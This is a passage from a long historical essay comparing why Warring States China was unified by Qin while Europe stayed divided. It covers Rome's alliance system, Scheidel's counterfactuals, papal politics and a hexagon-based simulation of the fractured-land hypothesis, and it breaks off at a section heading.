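In 312 BCE Qin was still weaker than either Qi or Chu, and the two were allies. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory if he would break with Qi. Chu's king agreed, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Angered, Chu's king launched two badly planned campaigns of revenge and lost both, and Qi did not intervene. Chu lost 600 *li* and two cities to Qin.

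A *li* was about half a kilometre. Historians disagree on whether the texts mean 600 square *li*, roughly 144 square kilometres, or a square 600 *li* on each side, about the size of Ireland. Either way, Chu gave up its most useful ally in return for a promise of land that nobody could enforce.

Qin had done something similar in 341. Its commander was unsure he could defeat Wei's army, so he invited the opposing general to his camp to discuss peace, took him prisoner and seized territory with little fighting. Stories this neat may have been embellished. But Hui's argument doesn't depend on the details of any one story, and bribes and broken promises appear throughout the period.

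By 257 BCE, Qin held about half the territory in the system. That is close to the share at which one state becomes unbeatable in the three-state model, and Hui thinks the other six states together could no longer match Qin. But land is only a rough measure of strength, and she warns against treating the outcome as settled. In 247, the only anti-Qin alliance with a single commander, a general from Wei, beat Qin's army and drove it back to the Yellow River.

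Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. The trick worked because a king has good reason to fear a victorious general with a large army. Having a single commander made the alliance effective, but it also let Qin break the alliance by removing one man. No effective alliance against Qin formed afterwards.

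### The last conquests

Waltz expects states to copy what works, so the six might have saved themselves by reforming as Qin had. All of them had tried some of the same reforms. But a state that has just lost its army and half its land struggles to reorganise itself, and by 284 only Zhao was still in good condition. In 260 Zhao also suffered a crushing defeat, after Qin had bribed officials to have Zhao's best commander dismissed.

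Hui adds that Qin killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its rivals could not recover. The sociologist Zhao wrote that the massacres caused a "demographic disaster" in Wei, Han and the state of Zhao, but Pines calls this patently wrong. He cites a chapter of the *Book of Lord Shang*, a Qin political text, which describes Wei and Han as having too many people for their land after their wars with Qin. Qin may well have destroyed trained armies, which take years to replace, but it evidently did not depopulate its rivals.

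The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought the weaker states had no good options. Those that submitted to Qin lost their land piece by piece, and those that kept rescuing weak neighbours wore themselves out. The states of Han and Wei eventually gave up territory without a fight.

In 236 BCE Qin switched from slow advances to rapid conquest. Its strategist Li Si argued that the other states might otherwise recover and form another alliance. Qin conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. It used bribes to keep them from helping one another. Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single Qin prefecture by the time they were conquered.

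Qin could absorb whole countries because its rivals had also built orderly administrations. The reforms that had helped these states fight also made it easier for Qin to turn their territory into new prefectures and counties of its own.

A shared belief in unity doesn't seem to have made conquest gentler. The philosopher Mencius had hoped for a unifier who did not enjoy killing, according to The American Interest's *How China Was Ruled*. Instead, the last remaining states called up men, women and teenagers to resist.

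### A Europe that might have gone the same way

Hui asks why Europe did not end up unified, as China did. France seemed to be heading that way early in the fifteenth century. The English had beaten it so badly that Charles VI accepted the king of England as his heir. His son, Charles VII, fought back, raised taxes sharply and in 1445 created Europe's first standing army, twenty companies of heavy cavalry. But he kept mercenaries in the infantry and continued to sell public offices.

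When his successors invaded Italy in 1494, they relied on these easier methods, hiring soldiers through contractors and borrowing from bankers. Kings were poor credit risks, so lenders often demanded control over future taxes, including the right to collect them. Kings therefore began the next war with less revenue and needed more loans. A ruler who wanted to give up these methods had to repay the debts and compensate everyone who had bought an office.

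The Habsburgs, France's main rivals, did much the same. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied or surrendered, and neither side could hold on to what it won. Hui borrows the historian Paul Kennedy's comparison of the two sides to exhausted boxers clinging to each other. On this account, the early European balance owed a great deal to the great powers' weakness, and they might have destroyed one another if they had been better organised.

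European rulers were also less ruthless toward their rivals than Qin had been. They subverted and sometimes assassinated them, but Hui says they rarely broke diplomatic norms without a decent excuse and never slaughtered defeated armies as Qin did. She thinks shared norms may be part of the reason. Another reason is that a ruler who depended on allies might later need an enemy as an ally.

Some later states did reform. Prussia began in the mid-seventeenth century, and Russia had strengthened itself enough to defeat Sweden in 1709. The French Revolution abolished the sale of offices and private tax collection. France introduced general conscription, collected its own taxes and promoted officers on merit, which is how Napoleon rose. His army was larger and cheaper than the mercenary armies before it, and he was good at isolating his enemies and defeating them one at a time. By 1810 he controlled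 most of the continent west of Russia.

### Why Napoleon failed

Hui thinks France's reforms fell short because they came too late and in a setting less favorable to a conqueror than Qin's, not because they were too weak in themselves.

Qin could draw on several centuries of experiments by other states, while France had to invent its system almost from nothing. Qin's reforms looked familiar to its neighbours and did not alarm them for decades, but other rulers recognised the danger from France at once because the French had overthrown a monarchy. Most of the countries Napoleon conquered also had weak administrations, so they were harder to turn into orderly parts of an empire.

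Napoleon also depended on other countries for troops. He took about 600,000 men to Russia in 1812, and his allies supplied half the troops and other resources. Qin is said to have sent the same number against Chu, all from its own population. France had about 25 million people, while all of Warring States China had perhaps 20 million. Ancient army figures are often inflated, but even a much smaller Qin army would have been remarkable for the time.

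Because Napoleon needed allies, he could not treat defeated states as Qin had. Spanish soldiers he had disbanded fought on as guerrillas. Prussia and Austria kept enough of their armies to rebuild when they turned against him. Britain, which he never managed to invade, could borrow cheaply from its own public and used the money to draw his allies away.

Some scholars say that Napoleon defeated himself by overexpanding, above all in Russia, and that the coalitions against him were weak. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole system must eventually attack neutrals and former partners, so what matters is when and how. Qin kept distant Qi neutral and attacked it last. Napoleon invaded Russia before he had finished the war in Spain or defeated Britain. His losses in Russia then encouraged Prussia and Austria to change sides, so overexpansion and balancing both contributed to his defeat.

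### Zhao's rival account

Dingxin Zhao's *The Confucian-Legalist State* (2015) also begins with war but gives merchants a larger part. Hearn (2018) explains in *The Idea of Competition in Dingxin Zhao's The Confucian-Legalist State* that Zhao thinks military and economic competition both drive societies forward because they produce clear winners and losers, but that military competition concentrates power while economic competition spreads it out. In China, constant war turned city-states into kingdoms and then into an empire, and merchants never became strong enough to matter much. In Europe, economic competition kept pace with military competition and eventually overtook it.

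Zhao and Hui disagree partly about whether Europe's rulers had a choice. Hui presents mercenaries and loans as mistakes that France might have avoided. If Zhao is right, French kings borrowed because Europe had rich lenders, and Chinese kings built tax offices because they had no such lenders. Qi Haixia reports a similar argument by the political scientist Jørgen Møller, who traces the difference to Europe's strong privileged groups, which limited what governments could do.

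Hui comes close to conceding this in her later chapter, which describes ancient China as an unusually pure case of war building states, partly because rulers there had no other sources of finance. Still, France had merchants and bankers and did reform after 1789, so private wealth may have delayed European reform by three centuries but didn't make it impossible.

Zhao has also objected to Hui's labels. In a passage that Qi Haixia quotes, he says that Chinese states in the early period took "self-defeating" measures too, and he asks how anyone can know that Europe's methods reduced its states' power. Hui counts Britain's public debt, for example, as self-strengthening, and because Britain borrowed more successfully than any other state, the label could seem to be based on the result. But an observer could have told Britain and France apart before either won or lost, because Britain's own officials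 collected much of the tax that backed its debt, while France had sold or leased out much of its tax collection.

Zhao argues that Qin was the state that centralised because its aristocracy had always been weak and its rulers had learned simple government from pastoral neighbours. Pines, a specialist, disputes this, replying that Qin had inherited the heartland of the Zhou kings, kept to conservative Zhou customs before Shang Yang, and suffered the same noble feuds as other states in the fifth century BCE. Pines's points fit Hui's account better than Zhao's, because they suggest that Qin's strength came from its reforms rather than its origins.

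Qi Haixia thinks that diplomacy mattered more than reform. Wei had reformed before Qin did, and other states still stopped it, so reform alone can't explain Qin's success. In her account, Qin befriended distant states while it attacked nearby ones, which made it seem less threatening and let it avoid the kind of coalition that had ruined Wei and Qi. This explains the years before 284 well, but it explains less about the following decades, when Qin's intentions were plain and the other states still failed to unite. By then it mattered more that only Qin could replace its losses.

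### Japan's unification

Japan is a third case. Central authority broke down there after 1467, and regional lords fought one another for more than a century. Oda Nobunaga conquered much of central Japan before he died in 1582. By 1590 all the major lords had submitted to his successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the struggle after Hideyoshi's death, became shogun in 1603 and destroyed Hideyoshi's heir at Osaka in 1615.

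Scholar's Stage, a blog on history and strategy, compares this period with Warring States China and early modern Europe. In all three, massed infantry replaced small forces of noble cavalry, governments learned to tax and conscript people directly, and the number of states fell. Scholar's Stage argues that war removes weak governments more than it strengthens governments. It also points out that rulers often carried out reforms in peacetime and for reasons unrelated to war. This suggests another reason why badly run states lasted so long in Europe. France and Spain could survive with bad finances as long as each one's main enemy was no better organised.

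In the 1570s several Japanese lords tried to balance against Nobunaga by forming a league with Buddhist temples and the shogun, but they coordinated poorly, and he defeated most of them separately. Much the same happened to Qin's opponents, so the Japanese case supports Hui's claim that domination can win outside China.

The ending was different in Japan, where Hideyoshi combined force with negotiation. He led huge armies into Kyushu in 1587 and against the Hōjō family in 1590, so Scholar's Stage goes a little far in saying that he unified Japan by negotiation and not by conquest. But he usually let lords keep some of their land if they submitted. The Shimazu of Kyushu surrendered and kept much of theirs, while the Hōjō held out and lost everything. Offers like these gave the remaining lords less reason to fight to the end or to risk an alliance.

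Japan's unification was also less complete than Qin's. Under the Tokugawa, lords still governed their own domains, collected taxes and kept soldiers, so Japan was somewhere between hegemony and unification. The lords had never been quite as independent as the Chinese states, since they all still recognised the emperor in Kyoto. Japan therefore shows that a conqueror can end a long period of division without an administration like Qin's, as long as it leaves many of its former rivals in place.

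## The view that institutions decided: how Rome absorbed its rivals and why no one rebuilt its empire

Like the Tokugawa, Rome left many defeated enemies in place, but it did so on a much larger scale and made them fight in its next wars. Historians who explain Rome's rise this way stress its institutions, the lasting rules about who owed Rome soldiers and what they got in return. Some of them think institutions also explain why no later ruler rebuilt the empire.

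### How Rome turned enemies into soldiers

In 338 BCE Rome won a war against its Latin neighbours, broke up their league and made separate terms with each city. The people of some cities became full Roman citizens. Others became citizens who served in the army and paid Roman taxes but could not vote. Several cities kept their own citizenship, but their people could marry Romans and trade with them on equal terms.

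Over the next seventy years Rome conquered the rest of the Italian peninsula and made most of its peoples allies. An ally kept its own laws and paid no regular tribute, but it gave up its foreign policy and had to send troops whenever Rome asked. Some communities later gained a higher status. For example, Rome defeated the Sabines, northeast of the city, in 290, and they could vote by 268.

Rome usually also took some of a beaten enemy's land and settled colonists on it. The colonies guarded roads and river crossings in hostile country. They also gave farms to poor men, which increased the number of men Rome could call up, since it normally drafted only property owners.

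Because allies owed soldiers rather than money, Rome gained little from them in peacetime. In war, allied soldiers took a share of the plunder, and some received land. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021) compares the republic to a criminal gang that compensates its victims by enrolling them in further crimes. Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE.

Hui sees dependence on allies as a weakness in a conqueror, and Napoleon's allies did desert him. Allies made up more than half of the men Rome could call on, yet most stayed loyal. One reason is that each ally had a treaty with Rome but not with the other allies, so a joint revolt was hard to organise. Another is that the leading families of the allied cities benefited from the alliance.

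The Carthaginian general Hannibal tested this loyalty when he invaded Italy in 218. At Cannae, in 216, his army killed about 50,000 Roman and allied soldiers in a day. Capua and much of the south then went over to him, but the Latin colonies and most of central Italy stayed with Rome. In 209 twelve of the thirty Latin colonies told Rome they had no more men or money to send, but they still did not join Hannibal.

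Machiavelli thought a republic had to choose between peace at home and an empire. Sparta admitted few foreigners and Venice kept its common people unarmed, so both were peaceful at home, but neither could hold on to large conquests. Rome armed its poor and took in foreigners, which led to constant quarrels between nobles and commoners but gave it an army big enough to conquer its neighbours.

Deudney (2007), in *'A Republic for Expansion'*, applies this old view of Rome to balance-of-power theory. Waltz gave little weight to states' constitutions. If Rome's constitution let it draw more soldiers from each conquest than its rivals could from theirs, the theory leaves out something important. But conquest also undermined the republic. By the first century BCE, soldiers looked to their generals for land, and the generals fought one another until one of them, Augustus, ruled alone.

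### How many men Rome had

The best-known figures for Rome's manpower come from Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BCE. In 225 BCE, with an army of Gauls approaching, Rome counted the men in Italy who could bear arms. Polybius puts the total at more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry, and about three-fifths of them came from Rome's allies. Hannibal reached Italy seven years later with about 26,000 men.

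Modern historians doubt the total. Peter Brunt argued in *Italian Manpower* (1971) that Polybius counted some men twice, by adding the troops in the field to registers that already included them. Historians also disagree about whether the registers covered all adult men or only those young enough to fight. If they covered only the younger men, Italy had many more people than the three million or so that Brunt's reading implies.

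In any case, Rome could not have armed everyone on the list. Koyama uses an estimate of 160,000 men for the army of 225 and compares it with later states:

| State | Year | Army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | 1700 | 800,000 | 0.5% |
| Roman Empire | 100 CE | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| France | 1695 | 400,000 | 2% |
| Prussia | 1750 | 150,000 | 4% |
| Roman Republic | 225 BCE | 160,000 | 5.3% |
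| Sweden | 1707 | 120,000 | 8.5% |

The Roman percentage assumes a population of three million. If the true population was twice that, the rate falls to about 2.7%, which is still higher than France's wartime rate under Louis XIV. Sweden's effort soon ruined its army, while Rome kept up high rates for several centuries.

Rome's eastern rivals had good armies but could not easily replace them. The Seleucid kingdom in Asia and the Ptolemaic kingdom in Egypt each relied on a core of about 36,000 heavy infantry and cavalry, plus some 15,000 mercenaries. A king who lost that core in one battle usually had to make peace. Rome, by contrast, lost several armies to Hannibal and raised new ones.

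### The crisis of 201 to 200 BCE

From about 280 BCE, three great powers, Macedon, the Seleucids and Egypt, kept one another in check in the eastern Mediterranean. By 201 Egypt was failing. A native revolt had cost the dynasty much of the countryside and its tax revenue, and the new king, Ptolemy V, was a small child. According to *The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic* (Eckstein 2009), Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III made a pact to destroy the regime and take its possessions.

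The smaller states did what balance-of-power theory predicts. Pergamum and Rhodes were bitter rivals, but they allied against Philip. Athens asked Egypt for help and got only vague replies. In the autumn of 201, envoys from Pergamum, Rhodes, Athens and Egypt came to Rome to ask it to intervene.

Rome was in poor shape for another war. Livy's census figures show about 270,000 adult male citizens before Hannibal's invasion, 137,000 in 209 and 219,000 by 201. Eckstein doesn't trust the exact numbers but thinks the trend is clear. The Gauls of northern Italy had just beaten a Roman army, and in 200 they destroyed the colony of Placentia. Roman voters at first refused to approve a war in Greece, and some of the men drafted for it mutinied in 199. Senators knew so little about Greece that they still needed its geography explained to them in the third year of the war.

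Eckstein argues that the envoys changed the senators' minds. He reckons that if Antiochus had gained control of Egypt's resources, he might eventually have had three times the military strength of Carthage under Hannibal, and that Philip might have had twice Carthage's strength. Hannibal had set out from Spain, so the senators knew that a distant enemy could reach Italy. Greeks and Romans also admired strong states that protected the victims of aggression. In 200 Rome sent Philip an ultimatum, he rejected it, and the war began.

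The Greeks had some idea of the risks of turning to Rome. A Rhodian diplomat had publicly attacked its conduct in Greece in 207, six years before Rhodes asked for its help. But Rome was across the Adriatic, and the kings were close by. According to the blogger ahorbinski's notes on one of Eckstein's earlier books, Eckstein argues that the weaker states saw Rome as "the least threatening great power".

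Levy and Thompson found that later European states often sided with Britain for the same reason. Unlike Britain, Rome had Italy's reserves as well as a fleet that controlled the western Mediterranean.

Rome defeated Philip in 197 BCE and took its troops out of Greece in 194. It soon came back to fight Antiochus, defeated him by 189, and abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168. Each war left fewer states able to oppose it. The four states that had asked Rome for help fared badly in the end. Rome stripped Rhodes of its mainland territories after 168, inherited Pergamum from its last king in 133, sacked Athens in 86 and annexed Egypt in 30 BCE.

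So the Greeks' attempt to balance against two nearby kings brought in the outsider that came to rule them all. It was a reasonable choice for each of them, since the likely alternative was rule by Philip or Antiochus. Egypt gained another 170 years as a separate kingdom from it. In 168 BC a Roman envoy ordered a later Seleucid king to leave Egypt, and he left. But by helping Rome break the two kingdoms, the Greeks removed the only powers that could have helped them resist Rome later.

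In a line that Kaufman and colleagues quote, Waltz claimed that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", but in Rome's case balancing led to hegemony. The three-state model used to defend balance-of-power theory has a fixed set of players, so a threatened state cannot bring in a fourth. Real systems have states outside them, and one of these may be stronger than any state inside.

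### Whether Rome would have come anyway

Some historians think the invitation mattered much less. A 2013 review of Eckstein's *Rome Enters the Greek East* in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review traces the dispute to William Harris, who argued in 1979 that Rome was exceptionally aggressive and went east to expand its power. On that view, the embassies gave the Senate an excuse. Eckstein replies that Rome was warlike, but so were its neighbours and victims, because no state in the region survived for long otherwise.

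Scholars have also suggested that the envoys exaggerated or even invented the pact between the kings. Eckstein cites an inscription from Bargylia, in what is now southwestern Turkey, as new evidence that the pact was real.

The voters' first refusal counts against Harris's argument, since it suggests Rome wasn't looking for this particular war. But they gave way within months, and a state that had been at war for nearly all of the previous two centuries would probably have found a reason to go east eventually. The embassies probably affected the timing more than the outcome, though they also made the conquest easier by giving Rome allies, bases and a respectable cause.

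The Roman historian Livy had already asked whether anyone could have stopped Rome earlier. In *Ab urbe condita*, he imagines Alexander the Great crossing to Italy with no more than 30,000 infantry and 4,000 cavalry, and finding its peoples either allied to Rome or already beaten by it. His account is patriotic and dates Rome's dominance decades too early. When Alexander died in 323 BC, Rome was still fighting the Samnites of the central Apennines for control of the region.

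In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the Stanford ancient historian Walter Scheidel disagrees with Livy. He looks for points at which a small, plausible change would have stopped Rome, and he finds the best ones in Alexander's time. Italy then lay at the edge of the region's main political and military networks, so Rome could grow without much interference from the great powers. From the third century BCE, Rome's advantage in manpower made failure less and less likely, and Scheidel thinks even Hannibal was unlikely to stop it.

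If that is right, the Greeks were already too late in 201 BC. They could have refused to invite Rome, but rival states have few good choices left once they have let an outsider grow for a century.

### Why nobody rebuilt the empire

At its height Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people. Scheidel finds that no later power ruled more than about 20%. He compares populations because land area can be misleading. In 1815, for example, Russia held half of Europe's land but only about a quarter of its people. Russia's share suggests that his 20% is a little low, and counting Napoleon's satellite states with France would also raise the figure, but both shares are still far below Rome's.

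Harris, in *The long-term evolution of Roman power*, notes that Rome's empire lasted longer than any except China's, so its fall needs less explaining than the fact that no one replaced it. Large regions that have had one great empire usually get another. Scheidel thinks Rome's was not replaced partly because its success was a fluke that depended on its position at the edge of the older civilisations, mass conscription and control of the sea.

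Control of the sea held the empire together. The city of Rome had around a million people at its largest, and Turchin (2020), in *Review of Escape from Rome*, points out that it could feed them only by shipping grain from North Africa and Egypt. He adds that Europe's peninsulas stayed well connected after the empire fell. The sea routes remained, but no later state controlled the whole Mediterranean coast.

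The loss of the tax system did more lasting damage. Roman emperors had taxed land and used the money to pay soldiers. In the kingdoms that replaced the western empire, rulers increasingly rewarded their followers with land, and the old taxes gradually disappeared over several generations. This made disloyal commanders harder to control, because a king had to take back an estate by force when he could simply have stopped paying a salary. Each grant also left him with less land to reward other followers.

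Kings then had to persuade landowners with their own soldiers to fight. They bargained with them, and later with towns and bishops, and estates and parliaments grew out of this bargaining. Koyama, reviewing Scheidel, remarks that bargaining eventually made European rulers more secure, since those who negotiated faced fewer revolts and coups. But it also made conquest on a Roman scale harder, because a would-be emperor had to beat other kings and then build a tax system from nothing while nobles, independent cities and the Church resisted him.

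### Seven chances to try again

Scheidel then examines seven occasions between the sixth and nineteenth centuries when someone might have built an empire like Rome's. He concludes that a small change to events would not have been enough in any of them.

Justinian, who ruled the surviving eastern empire from Constantinople, had perhaps the best chance of rebuilding the Roman empire. He sent about 15,000 soldiers to North Africa in 533 and conquered it within a year. Italy took him nearly twenty years, and plague struck the empire during the war. In 568, three years after his death, the Lombards invaded Italy and took much of it. A milder plague might have let his successors keep more of Italy, but the eastern empire never had the manpower that the republic had used to conquer and hold the west.

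Two centuries later the Franks ruled most of western Europe under Charlemagne, whom the pope crowned emperor in 800. He had no general land tax, and his armies consisted largely of nobles and their followers. The Frankish custom of dividing a kingdom among sons is probably not enough to explain the empire's collapse, because the empire avoided its first planned division by chance. Charlemagne planned to divide it among three sons, but two died before him, and Louis inherited nearly everything in 814. Louis's own sons still fought over the empire and split it in 843.

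The Arab empire that took Spain in the eighth century was breaking up, and Spain had its own ruler by 756. The Mongols could beat European armies in the 1240s, but Koyama doubts they could have held land so far from the pastures their horses needed. The German emperors of the Middle Ages fought the popes and their own princes. Coalitions stopped the Habsburgs, and later Louis XIV and Napoleon.

It's hard to know how far to trust these tests, because a historian judges each case knowing how it turned out. Scheidel's results match the record suspiciously well, with Rome almost bound to succeed after 300 BCE and everyone else almost bound to fail. Even if each of the seven attempts had only an independent one-in-ten chance, there was a 52% chance that at least one would succeed, or 30% if each had a one-in-twenty chance. To show that Europe's division was robust, Scheidel therefore has to show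 that the odds in each case were very low, and the argument from taxes and nobles is better evidence for that than any single retelling of events.

Koyama similarly complains that Scheidel tests Europe's history much more closely than any other region's, and that nobody has yet done the same for a hypothetical China that stayed divided.

### The popes against the emperors

Anna Grzymala-Busse, a political scientist, thinks popes kept central Europe divided on purpose. German emperors had once chosen popes, and the popes of the eleventh century fought to free themselves from the emperors' control. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Hohenstaufen emperors tried to rule both northern Italy and Sicily, which would have surrounded the pope's lands. The popes excommunicated them, paid other rulers to fight them and declared crusades against them.

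While the emperors were away fighting in Italy, German princes and Italian cities took over taxes and courts. The last Hohenstaufen died in 1268, and papal power declined soon afterwards, but the princes and cities did not want to give up these powers, and Germany and Italy stayed divided until the nineteenth century. Popes treated England much more gently, and for most of this period France too, because they needed the support or neutrality of those kings. Both kingdoms built central governments early.

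To test this, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christian Europe into squares 100 kilometres on a side and counted the state borders that crossed each square between 1000 and 1800. This gave her over 105,000 observations. She also counted papal conflicts in each square, including wars that popes paid for, crusades against Christian rulers and attempts to depose kings. She compared each square with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all of Europe at once.

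Up to 1350, squares with more papal conflict had more borders. This held after she accounted for parliaments, cities, self-governing towns and inheritance rules, and the effect was strongest inside the Holy Roman Empire. For 1450 to 1750, the link disappeared once she accounted for the spread of Protestantism. Wars between secular rulers were not associated with fewer borders in either period, which is a problem for Tilly's theory that war built larger states.

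Comparing a square with itself over time rules out mountains and other fixed features as the cause, but it can't rule out things that changed at the same time as papal policy. A weakening emperor, for example, might invite challenges from both ambitious princes and hostile popes. Grzymala-Busse replies that the popes attacked the Hohenstaufens because the dynasty was strong, and that the empire broke up afterwards. The order of events supports her, though the emperors must also have helped the princes by choosing to spend so much time in Italy.

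La Vie des idées' *The ecclesiastic roots of the modern state*, a review of her book, describes her case as the revival of an old argument and says it faces several obstacles. Scheidel's account suggests one. He holds that churches interfere more when rulers are too weak to control them, and the emperors in Constantinople firmly controlled their own church. On this view, the popes could divide central Europe partly because the collapse of Roman taxation had already left its rulers weak. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since weak rulers could have allowed the popes to grow strong, and the popes could then have kept those rulers weak.

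The popes took the same risk as the Greeks had in 201. They invited in a French prince, Charles of Anjou, to get rid of the Hohenstaufens, and he conquered southern Italy and Sicily. He too became uncomfortably powerful, and later popes looked to Germany for help against him. But Charles lacked Rome's reserves. The Sicilians revolted in 1282, the king of Aragon came to their aid, and Charles lost the island. Inviting an outsider into a quarrel is much safer when others are strong enough to drive him out.

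### China's reunifications

China also broke up, but it kept coming back together. The Han dynasty fell in 220 CE and left three rival states. The Jin dynasty reunited them in 280 but lost the north within forty years. The Sui reunited the country in 589. After another collapse, the Song had recovered most of it by 979. The Song later lost the north to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, and by 1279 the Mongols had conquered the whole country.

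According to Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, Europe had an average of nearly 85 independent states between 1000 and 1799, while China had 1.5. China's average is above one because the country was divided for much of the first three centuries of that period.

Scheidel explains the difference partly by taxes. Chinese conquerors took over or rebuilt a land tax, so a new dynasty could pay a large army and hold what it won. He also gives weight to China's exposed frontier with the steppe. The tax argument works well for the sixth century, when the Sui ended the long division, but less well for later periods.

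By the eleventh century China had powerful local families too. In 1069, when the Song faced dangerous neighbours, the minister Wang Anshi began reforms to strengthen the army and the central treasury. Leading politicians opposed him and had the reforms abolished by 1085. According to Broadstreet, marriage had left some politicians with relatives clustered near home, and these politicians opposed the reforms because they preferred to keep money in their own district, where their kin provided protection. By the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries the Qing state collected no more than 1% of the economy in taxes.

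Qing China also had a weak treasury and strong local families, which Scheidel blames for Europe's division, but they did not divide it. One possible reason is that these families owed their rank to examinations held by the central government. They wanted the state to leave them alone, but they also wanted their sons to hold office in it. A Chinese landowner who broke away would have lost the main source of his family's standing, whereas a European duke who broke away from his king kept his title and income.

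### Whether belief in unity came first

Yuri Pines gives ideas more weight than most of these accounts do. In *The Everlasting Empire* (2012) he argues that well before Qin unified China in 221 BCE, Chinese thinkers who disagreed about almost everything else had come to believe that only unity could bring lasting peace. When a king asked Mencius how the world could be settled, Mencius answered that it would be settled through unity. Pines knows of no thinker from the period who defended the permanent independence of the separate states.

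The thinkers believed in unity because treaties such as the peace of 546 had failed to last and each century brought larger wars. If no agreement among rival states could hold, the only remedy left was to end the rivalry. On this account, the belief in unity grew out of the failure of the state system, and Qin's conquest brought about what educated people already expected.

Treating the belief as a cause raises two problems. Most of the surviving books reached us through scholars at the Han court, who had little reason to preserve a defence of division. And the rulers of the time did not act as if unity mattered more than survival, since Qin had to conquer all six of its rivals.

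Europe had a similar ideal of unity, but evidently the ideal was not enough without the means to carry it out. The poet Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that only a single emperor could keep the peace, and the German emperors claimed to be the heirs of Rome. The emperors, however, lacked the tax system and army to enforce this claim, and by Dante's time lawyers had begun to argue that a king had no superior in his own kingdom.

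The belief probably had more effect after 221 BCE than before. Under four centuries of Han rule, it gained the support of an administration, a body of texts and a class of officials whose living depended on it. When the empire broke up, regional rulers usually claimed to be the rightful emperor of the whole country rather than just king of their own region. These claims made it harder to agree on a lasting division, and they gave officials on the losing side less reason to resist a winner who would employ them.

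Even then, rulers could set the ideal aside when they lacked the strength to enforce it. In 1005 the Song emperor made peace with the Liao, a northern dynasty he could not defeat. He paid them silver and silk every year. The two rulers addressed each other as brothers, and both used the title of emperor. The peace lasted for more than a century.

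## The view that land and frontiers decided the outcome

Some scholars use geography to explain why China kept reuniting and Europe stayed divided, whoever ruled them. Mountains and coastlines stay in place even when a ruler changes the tax system or the army. These scholars point to both the land inside each region and the enemies beyond its borders.

### Diamond's fractured land and Hoffman's objection

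Jared Diamond, an American geographer, made the best-known case for this view in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). He argued that high mountains, dense forests and a deeply indented coast split Europe into peninsulas, islands and basins that could each support a state. China had a smoother coast and no large island close to the mainland. *Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) quotes a later passage where Diamond points out that Taiwan and Hainan are each less than half the size of Ireland.

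Diamond also thought China had a natural centre. The Yellow River and the Yangtze both run from west to east through fertile valleys, and the country between them is fairly easy to cross. The two regions therefore merged early into a single core that could dominate the rest. Once a unified state existed, he wrote, geography kept any other part of China from gaining lasting independence.

In 2015 the economic historian Philip Hoffman objected to Diamond's argument, pointing out that China is much more mountainous than Europe. Mountains cover over 37% of modern China but little more than 10% of Europe. Leaving out Tibet, which is part of modern China, doesn't help Diamond's case much. In China proper, the old farming country south of the Great Wall and east of the Tibetan plateau, more than 33% of the land lies above 1,000 metres, against about 6% in Europe. Hoffman added that mountains separate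 northern China from the south, while no natural barrier separates France from Germany.

In the final version of *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues reply that the location of mountains matters more than their total area. The Alps and the Pyrenees separate France from Italy and Spain, protecting rich regions from one another. Most of China's mountains are in the south and west, leaving the Central Plain around the Yellow River almost unbroken.

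This deals with Hoffman's percentages but not with his point about France and Germany, which share a plain that continues into Poland. The reply is that the European plain is a long strip open to invasion from several directions, whereas the Central Plain is compact and lies between the Tibetan plateau and the Pacific. That may be right, but it is easy to find a geographic explanation for an outcome that is already known. The four economists built a simulation to test the idea.

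### A world of hexagons

The simulation divides the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. China proper takes up 1,415 of them and western Europe 1,285. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs for 500 five-year rounds, until 1500 CE.

In each round, a hexagon may get into a conflict with a neighbouring hexagon. The chance is proportional to its farm output, measured by the calories that the best local cereal could yield there, because richer land is more tempting to seize. The most productive hexagon has a conflict in every round. More productive neighbours are also more likely to be the opponent. If different states own the two hexagons, they go to war; otherwise nothing changes.

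The odds depend on the total output of each state and on the ground they are fighting over. If states *i* and *j* have outputs *Y*ᵢ and *Y*ⱼ, and the ground has an obstacle score of *x*, state *i* wins with probability

*Y*ᵢ / (*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ) × 1 / (1 + *x*).

The obstacle score, *x*, combines ruggedness, heat and cold, and is taken from the rougher of the two hexagons. On flat, mild ground *x* is 0, so one side always wins, and a state with three times its rival's output has a 75% chance of winning. Very rugged ground, at the 90th percentile, has an *x* of 2 even in a mild climate, so two wars in three end in stalemate. The stronger state's chance of winning there falls to 25%, and the weaker state's to about 8%.

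The winner takes only the disputed hexagon, but it adds that hexagon's output to its own before the next war. Conquest therefore makes further conquest easier, and rough ground slows the process.

Wars across the sea follow stricter rules than wars on land. They can reach no farther than about 330 kilometres and break out a tenth as often, and a state can use only a third of the resources it holds on the other side of the water. A state fighting several wars at once divides its strength among them in proportion to its enemies' resources.

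States can also break up. In each round, a hexagon on a border may secede, with a probability equal to its obstacle score multiplied by the number of border hexagons in its state, divided by 100,000. For example, a hexagon with a score of 2 in a state with 100 border hexagons has a 0.2% chance of seceding. If wars or secessions cut a state in two on land, each part becomes a separate state.

The economists took the terrain effect from Trevor Dupuy, a military historian whose battle statistics suggest that defenders on difficult ground fight about twice as well as attackers. They kept the rate of secession low so that it wouldn't be the main cause of Europe's division. Even so, a state ruling all of western Europe would lose about 90 hexagons every 250 years, while one ruling China proper would lose about 22. The European state would therefore have to reconquer about four times as much land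 to stay the same size.

### China unifies and Europe does not

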